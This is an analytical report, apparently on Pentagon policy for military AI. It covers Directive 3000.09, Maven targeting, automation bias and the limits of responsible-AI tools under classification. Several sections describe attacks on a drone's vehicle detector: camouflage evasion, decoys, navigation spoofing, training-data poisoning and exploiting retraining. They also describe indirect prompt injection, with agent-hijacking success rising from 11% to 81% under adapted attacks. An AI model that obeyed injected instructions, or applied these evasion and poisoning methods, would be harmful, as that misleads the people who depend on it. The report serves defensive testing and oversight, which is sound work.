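|---|---|---|
| A supply road at the front | 50% | 97% |
| A road some way behind it | 10% | 78% |
| The example above | 2% | 39% |
| A quiet district | 0.2% | 6% |

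The software and its model card are the same in every row. If an operator learned to trust the software's marks near the front and then transferred to the quiet district, most of the marks they trusted there would be wrong. The team would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles falsely marked from 3% to about 0.2% for 90% of the marks to be right when 2% of traffic is military. To show at 95% confidence that it had done so, testers would need about 1,400 civilian vehicles with no false marks.

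During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually.

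A completed toolkit would hold useful facts about the vehicle detector, but a commander deciding on a strike needs different ones.

| What the toolkit would record | What the commander needs to know |
|---|---|
| The software marks some civilian lorries, and a named engineer is tracking the problem | How many of today's marks on this road are probably wrong |
| It finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 3% of others | Whether local traffic resembles the test traffic |
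| An operator looks at every mark | How long this operator looked, and what else indicates a launcher |
| Civilians are among the stakeholders | Who is near the vehicle now, and what a strike would do to them |

A team filling in a form months beforehand could not supply what is in the right-hand column, but the left-hand column can still help. A commander who has the 3% figure and a rough idea of the traffic can work out that a mark in the quiet district is very weak evidence.

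### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Much depends on the definition of autonomy. A weapon that chooses its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent to hit a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

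Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a person does not have to approve each target. The vagueness has a purpose, since a crew facing incoming missiles has seconds to decide and the planners of an air strike may have days. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. This makes it hard to prove that a weapon fails to meet the standard.

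The testing rules are more concrete. Testers must use realistic conditions and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and after later changes they must check that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense set no error limit in the directive, but it told the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and to work with CDAO on "concrete, testable requirements" for the five ethical principles. The toolkit still leaves thresholds to each team, so that work looks unfinished, at least judging by public documents.

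Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews require approval from the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first also requires approval from the research under secretary, and the second from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, takes account of risks to non-targets, and has been through a legal review. A weapon may need both reviews again if its algorithm, mission, environment or set of targets later changes substantially. The department's flow chart for the process includes a box labelled "Do not develop or field the system", which neither NIST nor CDAO put in their tools.

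Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review.

| Exempt from senior review | An example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose |
| Supervised defence of bases, vehicles and ships with people in them, against equipment and not people | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also against equipment | A gun on a robot boat that shoots down drones |
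| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables a drone's radio |

These weapons must still meet the directive's other standards, including those on testing and legal review. The exemptions are sensible where speed is essential, but the Patriot batteries of 2003 did much the same work as the defences in the second row. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need".

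Outsiders have little way to judge how strict the reviewers are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on it for any particular weapon.

### Why the vehicle detector escapes

The directive does not cover the surveillance drone, because the Pentagon excluded both unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It would cover an armed drone carrying the same detector. A weapon that uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank selected targets is semi-autonomous if an operator still decides which ones to engage. The armed drone would therefore need realistic testing, a screen that operators can understand and a legal review, but not approval from the senior officials.

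A program that runs on a server and suggests targets for many different weapons is harder to classify. It does the same job as the detector on the armed drone, but it isn't part of any one weapon. CSIS observes that people still read the Pentagon's definition as covering the drone or the munition, not the software that directs it.

The case for leaving such programs out is reasonable, because three of the department's most senior officials could not review every map and intelligence database that contributes to a strike, and a person remains responsible for the decision. But the Pentagon's directive sets no minimum for how long that person must look at a target or how much information they must have. The system stays in the semi-autonomous category whether they study a target for ten minutes or approve it after one second.

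### Maven in the Iran campaign

The gap became important in 2026, when American forces used software of this kind on a very large scale. In March, according to CSIS, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a program of record, giving it an established place among the Pentagon's programs. The current system, from the software company Palantir, finds objects in video and also combines intelligence for targeting.

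In Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take this figure from the Washington Post's reporting in March. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data, reported by Breaking Defense, showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day on average, and the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

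A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target could get more attention than that because many people work at the same time. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take about 105 people. Many targets on the first day of a planned campaign are also likely to be fixed sites, such as air bases, that analysts have studied for years.

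The published figures do not include how many people checked the targets, how many suggestions they rejected, or how many were wrong. The number rejected would be especially informative, because if analysts rejected a third of the suggestions, they were probably examining them. If they rejected almost none, either the software was extremely good or the checking was a formality, and the speed alone does not show which.

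### Whether people check what a computer recommends

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models will encourage this bias because their recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affects people's decisions in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* In a simulated flight task, students had to watch a set of gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of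 the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

If drone operators behaved like this, they would accept about 19 of the 29 wrong marks in the example. If they also accepted all 19 correct marks, about half of the vehicles they reported to the commander would be civilian. Trained soldiers may well do better than students who knew that nobody could get hurt, though they may do worse at the end of a long shift.

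Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to soldiers. If it does, operators who take a short introductory course could be more likely to accept a wrong mark than those who take none.

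This is a serious problem for a policy that classifies software by whether a person makes the final choice. The person's checking also has an error rate, which can change with workload, training and the quality of the software. For weapons, the services must certify that operators' training equips them to exercise appropriate judgement, but the directive imposes no such duty for software that counts only as decision support.

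### The revision that was due in September

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The new text has to be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also for AI that people can monitor and correct. The update could therefore loosen or tighten the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document now at the centre of an argument in Washington about guardrails for bombing with AI. Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight but feasible if the changes were modest.

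On 13 August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, but it could have issued one without announcing it, so it is unknown what, if anything, has changed.

The Pentagon expects to field many more weapons of the kind the directive covers. A memorandum of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Under the directive's 2023 text, each new type that selects its own targets would need two senior reviews unless an exemption or waiver applied.

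Analysts disagree about how far a revision should go. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the definitions but keep their basic structure. CSIS proposes a wider definition that includes pure software, but it would still leave out the vehicle detector, and also Maven as long as people approve its targets. However, CSIS also says the directive would then apply to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader and could include the detector. The Pentagon would have to choose between the first version, which misses most of the software now in use, and the second, which might overwhelm the reviewers.

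The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would instead write the senior review into law and define what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and return to manual control. The system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The records would be valuable because investigators could compare what the software recommended with what the operator did. But a drone could have all the other features even if its operator accepted every target the software marked. The committee would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

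### Is it worth using civilian tools anyway?

The choice of tools affects current projects. The Pentagon projects that GAO surveyed for an October 2026 report included weapons for target recognition, according to Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

Some critics fear that civilian ethics tools lend undeserved legitimacy to military systems. A targeting program with a complete Responsible AI file looks ethically approved, although its developers may only have answered questions about data quality and staffing. Words such as "stakeholder" and "bias" can also make killing sound like a matter of product quality. A more specific legal objection is that developers could answer every question well and still build software that units will use in disproportionate attacks, because proportionality depends on circumstances the developers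 cannot know.

Defenders of the tools can point to gaps in weapons reviews. Lawyers usually review a new weapon before any unit has used it, and they need not ask who labelled the training images, whether the software marks one community's pickup trucks more often than another's, or whether operators have stopped checking. Civilian tools prompt a team to ask these questions, and the answers matter legally because a commander who does not know that 61% of marks are wrong cannot judge how much more verification a target needs.

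Teams need not stop using the tools because of the legal objection, though it is right about what the tools cannot do. The case for them is strongest in decision support, where they fit a little better and the other checks are weakest. An autonomous weapon must pass a legal review and, unless exempt, get approval from three officials. The vehicle detector must undergo operational testing, but it may reach a unit without either review. In that case, the toolkit may hold the first written record that the detector mistakes lorries for launchers, but teams are not required to use it.

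CDAO has weakened this defence by cutting human rights from the toolkit's questions. A drone team following the revised version could measure its false marks carefully without being asked to consider what happens to the people in the marked vehicles.

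## Do civilian tools hold up against an enemy who adapts?

Dust on the lens or a new make of lorry can accidentally make the drone's vehicle detector less accurate. A launcher crew that hangs up netting to defeat the detector is deliberately choosing the conditions in which the software has to work. If the engineers fix the problem, the crew can try something else. Most of the error rates and hazard ratings in civilian and military assurance are based on the assumption that failures are accidental.

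Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on software that learns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work for NIST, classifies the known attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

### Ways to attack the drone

The simplest attack is evasion, which means changing the model's input once the system is in service. Researchers have altered images so that software mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. A crew could disguise a launcher as a hay wagon with a net, paint or a plywood frame. The disguise would have to work from many heights and angles, but researchers can already design patterns that work despite such changes.

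The drone's infrared camera may help less than expected. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacking only one type of input can defeat a model that combines several.

The enemy can also use decoys. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the software marked about 48, and 19 of those marks were right. If the enemy adds 30 plywood launchers and the software marks 27 of them, the operator has about 75 marks to check, and only about a quarter are right.

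An enemy can jam the drone's radio links or send false information over them. The software uses the drone's height to judge vehicle size, so if a false navigation signal puts the drone at 2,000 metres when it is at 1,000, every vehicle will seem twice its true length. An ordinary lorry may then measure the same as a launcher.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. An attacker who can add images might teach the detector to ignore any launcher with a red stripe but perform normally otherwise. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because testers would have no reason to include launchers with red stripes. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is easier to notice because it lowers the model's scores on standard tests.

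One idea for improving the drone's software was to retrain it on the marks that operators dismiss. The enemy could exploit this by driving lorries disguised as launchers past the drone until operators had dismissed hundreds of marks. The retrained software might then ignore real launchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain this software on data collected during operation.

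An attacker can find a model's weak spots without having a copy of it, by submitting inputs and studying the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Launcher crews can't see the operator's screen, so they can learn only from whether they are struck, which is slow and dangerous. They could instead train a substitute detector on public pictures of military vehicles and test attacks on it, because attacks that work on one model often work on another. A crashed drone would be even more useful to them, since it contains the model itself. Engineers will have compressed that model to fit the drone's small computer, which can make it easier to fool.

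### Why an average misleads

Suppose engineers improve the detector until it misses a launcher in only 1% of ordinary views. The enemy then finds a disguise that always works, but has enough netting for only 30% of its launchers. If the software still misses 1% of the others, the overall miss rate is:

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.01) = 0.307, or about 31%

Nearly all of this comes from the disguise, so further work on ordinary views would help very little. Engineers can also include examples of attacks in the training data, a method called adversarial training. This makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images. The figures below for the hardened version are invented.

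| Version of the software | Misses in ordinary views | Launchers the enemy can hide | Misses against this enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Improved on ordinary views | 0.1% | 30% | 30.1% |
| Hardened by adversarial training | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |

In a test without an enemy, the hardened version would look four times worse than the original, so a contractor paid for accuracy would have no reason to offer it. But with these figures, the hardened version is the better choice if there is more than about a 15% chance that the enemy is using the disguise.

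More test flights over ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem. Suppose the software always misses launchers under one pattern of netting, which appears by chance in one view in 10,000. A random test of 299 views has a 97% chance of including no such view (0.9999^299 ≈ 0.97). Even if testers could measure the average miss rate perfectly, the netting would add only about 0.01 percentage points to it, but an enemy who knows about the netting can use it every time.

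The miss rate can also rise as the enemy learns. For example, crews might start with equal numbers of five patterns, which hide a launcher 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of the time, or 26% on average. If they notice after a few weeks which launchers survive and all switch to the best pattern, the software will miss at least 60% of launchers, although the software itself has not changed. The team could not detect this change from its records of dismissed marks.

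### Attacks that people have tried

Paul Scharre describes an informal trial against a military detector in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA spent six days training a robot's software to detect people, using marines who walked around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The story comes from a DARPA official, not a published experiment. A detector with six days' training is probably easy to beat, but the marines did it without any knowledge of machine learning.

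Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, as summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, studied a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. A test team should therefore try simple methods, such as a tarpaulin, before computer-designed patterns.

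Language models have a different weakness, called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. If a targeting aid reads intercepted messages, for example, the enemy could send one containing an instruction to describe launchers as water tankers.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. It gave office tasks, such as handling email, to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%. In another trial, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

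The percentages may not apply to current military systems, because that model dates from 2024 and office email is very different from targeting. The gap between 11% and 81% is still a warning for test offices, because a team that ran only the existing attacks would have reported 11%.

The Army also worries about attacks on the AI agents it wants for defending its networks. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an official said in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026).

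### What the tools and guidebooks ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers attacks only briefly. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models and training data as common concerns. It tells organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience but doesn't explain how to do the evaluation. Vassilev and colleagues supply much of the missing detail but, like the framework, don't set an acceptable level of risk.

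In the RAI Toolkit, CDAO asks whether a team has tried deliberate attacks, but leaves the team to choose them. Its risk guide, DAGR, is poorly suited to such attacks because it requires an estimate of their probability. The drone team might rate a disguise as "very unlikely" because nobody has seen one, but the real probability depends on whether the enemy discovers that it works. The team could then leave the weakness unfixed because of the low score, which would make the disguise more attractive to the enemy.

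The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems is more specific, although it excludes decision aids like the vehicle detector. It recommends using simulated enemy forces to look for weaknesses, repeating the attacks as testers learn more, and checking each layer of defence. It also recommends that red teams keep attacking a system after units receive it. The guidebook states that testers may wrongly predict how a real enemy will behave, and that few proven techniques exist.

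Operational testers have a firmer duty, since Manual 5000.101 requires them to test against deliberate deception and data poisoning. But Courtney objects that the manual does not make red-teaming a formal phase of model testing, and that Congress's security requirements are handled separately. A detector could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy to fool. Courtney would require every AI programme to pass attack testing before it can proceed.

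Some of the safeguards the Pentagon recommends also work better against accidents than against enemies. A runtime monitor might switch the marking off when an image looks unlike the training data, but an enemy can design a disguise that evades both the monitor and the detector. Vassilev and colleagues cite papers in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences. Tramèr has also shown that detecting such inputs is about as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

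Three defences have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Its mathematical guarantee covers only changes to the pixels up to a certain total size, so it might cover a faint pattern on a launcher's roof but not a tarpaulin over the whole vehicle. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes cannot alter a model's answer, but it is still hard to apply to large models.

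### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act

The United States Congress addressed these threats in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy has to cover threats including prompt injection, model tampering, extraction of models by outsiders, and malicious code hidden in model files. It also has to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on its current practices and their gaps.

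In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the United States Congress ordered a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, theft, tampering and data poisoning, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules to make contractors follow it, while weighing the benefits against how much this would slow AI down. Congress asked for a status update within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework itself, though Courtney says it is due by then.

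Neither section mentions evasion. Both lists of threats are open-ended, so the Pentagon could add it, but Congress wrote mainly about protecting models, data and supply chains from intruders. A launcher crew can use a net without breaking into any system, so the drone's contractor could meet every requirement that Congress names and still deliver a detector that a net defeats.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy or either report by early December 2026. It may have sent the reports to Congress, which does not have to release them. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner commentary published after the June deadline, argued that the framework's content matters more than whether the status report arrives.

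Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were still going through companies' comments. For now, program offices can ask contractors to assess themselves, so a security framework for AI built on CMMC would depend partly on another self-assessment.

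Stronger rules have some political support. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has described responsible AI partly as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely", and according to Lawfare, cybersecurity is one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

### Publishing a weakness

Suppose the drone's model card states that the software misses launchers under one pattern of netting. Operators need this information so they can look for the netting themselves or ask for a radar image. It would be even more useful to the launcher crew, who could hide under that netting. Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards mainly for readers who want a model to work, and did not have to plan for an enemy reading the section on limitations.

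Courtney's proposals would make the problem worse. The model card would have a standard section for the results of attack testing and would go with the model from one service to another. The receiving unit needs those results, but anyone who stole the card would have a tested list of ways to defeat the system.

Even if the weakness is kept secret, the enemy may find it by trial and error or with a substitute model, while operators who were never told about it continue to trust the system when its screen is empty. Civilian software companies often tell the maker about a flaw first and publish it once there is a fix. That works less well for a learned model, because retraining may take months and may not solve the problem.

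A detector's weakness in snow is safer to publish than a weakness against netting, because the enemy has to wait for snow to exploit the first but can buy netting at any time to exploit the second. A team could reasonably publish the kinds of attack it tested and its general results, and give the exact pattern that defeats the detector only to operators, testers and commanders. Other programme offices would also benefit from the details, since their detectors may share the weakness. In its draft of the defence act for 2027, a House Armed Services subcommittee has proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

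### The case for civilian red-teaming

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. AI companies adopted it for people who try to make a model misbehave. Armed forces have good reason to learn from their work. Civilian researchers have built free testing tools, public benchmarks and a detailed catalogue of attacks. They have also learned to design new attacks for each defence, because many defences that stopped known attacks soon failed against new ones.

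The Pentagon might give a red team an old launcher, $500 for materials and a week to hide it from the drone. If the team succeeds on the first morning with garden netting, the commander learns that cheap netting can hide a launcher, which hundreds of trials over ordinary traffic would probably not have revealed. If the team fails all week, the commander has some evidence that hiding a launcher takes more than $500 and a week's work, which matters because real crews are short of time and materials.

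If the red team makes 50 attempts and all fail, the testers cannot use the 3/n rule to claim that fewer than 6% of the enemy's attempts will succeed, because the 50 were not a random sample of the enemy's attempts. The result also depends on the red team's skill, and a contractor could choose a weak team.

Vassilev and colleagues argue that this kind of testing can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort required beyond what some attackers can manage, but cannot show that no attack remains. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will make it do so. They advise designers to assume that prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and to limit what the model is allowed to do. The equivalent for the drone would be to require a second source of information before anyone reports a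 launcher, and to keep searching roads where the software has marked nothing.

Civilian red teams cannot do all of this alone. Machine learning specialists may know how to design a pattern that confuses a detector, but not how long a crew needs to put up a camouflage net or what the crew usually carries in its truck. The drone's red team should include someone who has hidden vehicles from aircraft, and the team should attack the software again each time engineers retrain it.

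## What happens when the data, the model or the mission is secret?

The drone team has a good reason to keep some test results secret, such as which netting hides a launcher. Civilian methods for checking AI mostly depend on outsiders having access to information. Developers publish model cards, independent researchers audit products, teams consult the people a product may harm, and anyone can report a failure to a public database. On a classified project, people may see the material only if they have a security clearance and a "need to know", which means their job requires that particular information.

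### What takes the place of openness

The team can still write model cards and data cards, and the Pentagon's testing manual requires them even in secret programmes. The team can put the sensitive results in a classified annex that only cleared readers receive, and circulate the rest more widely.

The public learns much less. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI systems, but the Pentagon does not have to, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO's auditors chose the four Pentagon projects in that review from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes's *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Researchers cannot tell from the total alone whether any of the 378 uses involves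 marking vehicles. The Pentagon's first inventory, which GAO examined in 2022, left out classified activities.

Auditors with security clearances, from GAO and the Pentagon's own inspector general, take the place of independent researchers. The DoD inspector general's 2025 evaluation of how CDAO governs and buys AI is public in redacted form. It shows that CDAO had carried out one recommendation and agreed to act on another. But an evaluation of an office's management would not show whether a particular detector works. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others.

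Congress has more power than any auditor because it controls the money. Its armed services committees can demand classified briefings and attach classified annexes to their bills. But a senator who learns in a closed briefing that the detector mistakes water tankers for launchers can't normally ask an engineer without a clearance whether the Pentagon's explanation is believable.

Consultation has no good substitute, though a military lawyer or a specialist in civilian harm can speak for the lorry drivers. The team could also ask an aid agency which lorries it uses and how it marks them, without mentioning a drone. The answer might keep the software from flagging the agency's lorries, but the agency still couldn't object to the system because it wouldn't know about it.

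Secret incident reports make the first step of the RAI Toolkit difficult, because it requires a team to look up failures in similar projects. A team building a hiring program can search public databases and the press, but the drone team would find few failures of military detectors there, since units mostly record them in classified reports that stay within their command. The Senate committee's proposal to collect reports of autonomous weapon failures in one place would help only if cleared staff on other projects could search them.

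### Where the toolkit runs

The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an "impact level" (IL) based on how sensitive the information on it is. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), from DISA, the agency that runs many of the department's networks, offers program offices guidance on choosing a level. Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* describes the four levels in use. The drone examples are invented.

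| Level | Information it may hold | On the drone project | Does CDAO list a toolkit version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or non-critical | The blank toolkit questions | Yes |
| IL4 | Controlled but unclassified | Routine maintenance records | No, though IL5 gives stronger protection |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Design documents for the detector | Yes |
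| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | Surveillance footage, and disguises that defeat the detector | No |

Top Secret material is above the highest DoD cloud impact level, IL6. The step from IL5 to IL6 is large because IL6 data must be kept on dedicated infrastructure for classified information, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*.

CDAO therefore offers the toolkit up to the level just below the one where the drone's most important evidence would be. Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The Marine Corps answered that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about GAO's October report. This was one answer about one project, and CDAO may have added tools since, but it is consistent with CDAO's own list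 of levels.

The questions are not secret, so a team can read them on an ordinary network and write the answers on a Secret one. The team would lose the web version's filters and automatic suggestions, but that is a minor inconvenience. Using software on secret data is harder. Before using any of the roughly 70 programs in CDAO's catalogue to look for bias in Secret footage, the team would have to get the program approved and move it onto the classified network, then repeat both steps for every update.

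Commercial software also tends to reach secure networks late. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), an opinion article, describes a "parity gap" in which commercial clouds get new AI services and security improvements well before government clouds do. Agencies on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, may have to use older tools or improvise. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, a message to its personnel, lists access to the Pentagon's generative AI platform on more highly classified networks as a future improvement but gives no date.

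The Pentagon has been trying to get AI models onto classified networks faster. In May 2026 it announced agreements with several technology companies to deploy their AI there, and an official expected more models within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). CDAO has announced no similar push for the toolkit, so units may receive new models on Secret networks before they have the tools to assess them there.

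### Why test results do not simply add up

Suppose the contractor tests the detector on 900 civilian vehicles filmed on an open range, and it wrongly marks one. Government testers then try it on 100 civilian vehicles in Secret surveillance footage, and it wrongly marks 12. A combined report has to carry at least the higher classification, so the testers must write it on the Secret network. The contractor's uncleared engineers, who could fix the problem, can read only the results from the range.

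Copying the unclassified images up to the Secret network is usually manageable. Moving anything down from it is slower, because someone with the authority to release it must first check that it reveals nothing secret. The government's test images must not also appear in the training data. If the test images are Secret, someone has to copy the whole training set up to the Secret network to check.

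Combining two unclassified reports can also create a secret. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives the example of a satellite picture of a field. The picture alone may need no protection, but adding the date, the place and the satellite's orbit can make the result highly classified. A table of the detector's misses by height, light and terrain could become secret in the same way, since a launcher crew could use it to choose where and when to move.

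Even a fully cleared analyst shouldn't just add the numbers. Together the two tests give 13 wrong marks for 1,000 vehicles, or 1.3%, but this figure depends on how many vehicles each group happened to test. If the drone will fly over roads like those in the Secret footage, the rate will be closer to 12%. With 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, that is about 240 wrong marks a day instead of 26.

### Why a lesson may not travel

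Another programme may already have discovered the netting pattern that hides a launcher, and its detector may be built from the same publicly available model as the drone's. The drone's engineers all have Secret clearances, but these don't entitle them to read the other programme's files, and they may not know that the programme exists. The other programme could help them without revealing the pattern by circulating a short warning to test detectors built from that model against overhead netting. Somebody would have to write the warning and get a reviewer to approve its release.

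Overclassification makes this worse. Staff who are unsure how secret something is have reason to choose the higher level, since they may face punishment for a leak but rarely for excessive caution. The Mack Institute notes that such errors also slow the approval of intelligence for allies.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. GAO found in April 2026 that the Pentagon and three civilian departments and agencies had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had an AI system, since retired, that found disaster damage in aerial images. Officials knew that its model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They told the company but did not write it down for colleagues who might have used the same contract, even though no classification rule stopped them from doing so.

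The Pentagon agreed to start collecting such lessons. They are meant to go to an online repository that the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, runs for the whole government. The repository would suit advice on contract clauses, but presumably not a list of disguises. According to GAO, a branch of CDAO also plans to gather lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them within the Pentagon. Sharing them would be useful. Bot Mutiny recounts that Air Force officials told GAO they had trouble getting practices from other parts of the department while they were setting up their own oversight.

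### When the vendor keeps the secret

Companies withhold information from the Pentagon too. Bot Mutiny summarizes an Air Force response to the same GAO survey as saying that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Earlier, in 2022, a company would not explain its check for bias to the Defense Innovation Unit.

*Implementing Responsible AI*, a 2022 white paper from George Mason University, traces the conflict to how the Pentagon normally buys products. In a traditional contract, the department pays for at least part of the development and asks for enough technical data to have another company make or maintain the product. To apply the five ethical principles, the department needs to know how a model reaches its results, which can require the source code, the training data and the design. AI companies rarely give those to any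 customer. They sell subscriptions or a service, and they worry about losing their advantage over competitors.

If the drone's vendor refuses, the buyer has to fill in the model card from outside.

| Part of the model card | What the buyer can find out alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What its own units will do with the software | Uses the vendor never designed for |
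| Training data | Guesses, based on where the software fails | Where the footage came from, who labelled it and what is missing |
| Performance | Error rates on its own images | The vendor's own results, including bad ones |
| Version | Whether answers to a fixed set of images have changed | What the vendor changed, and why |

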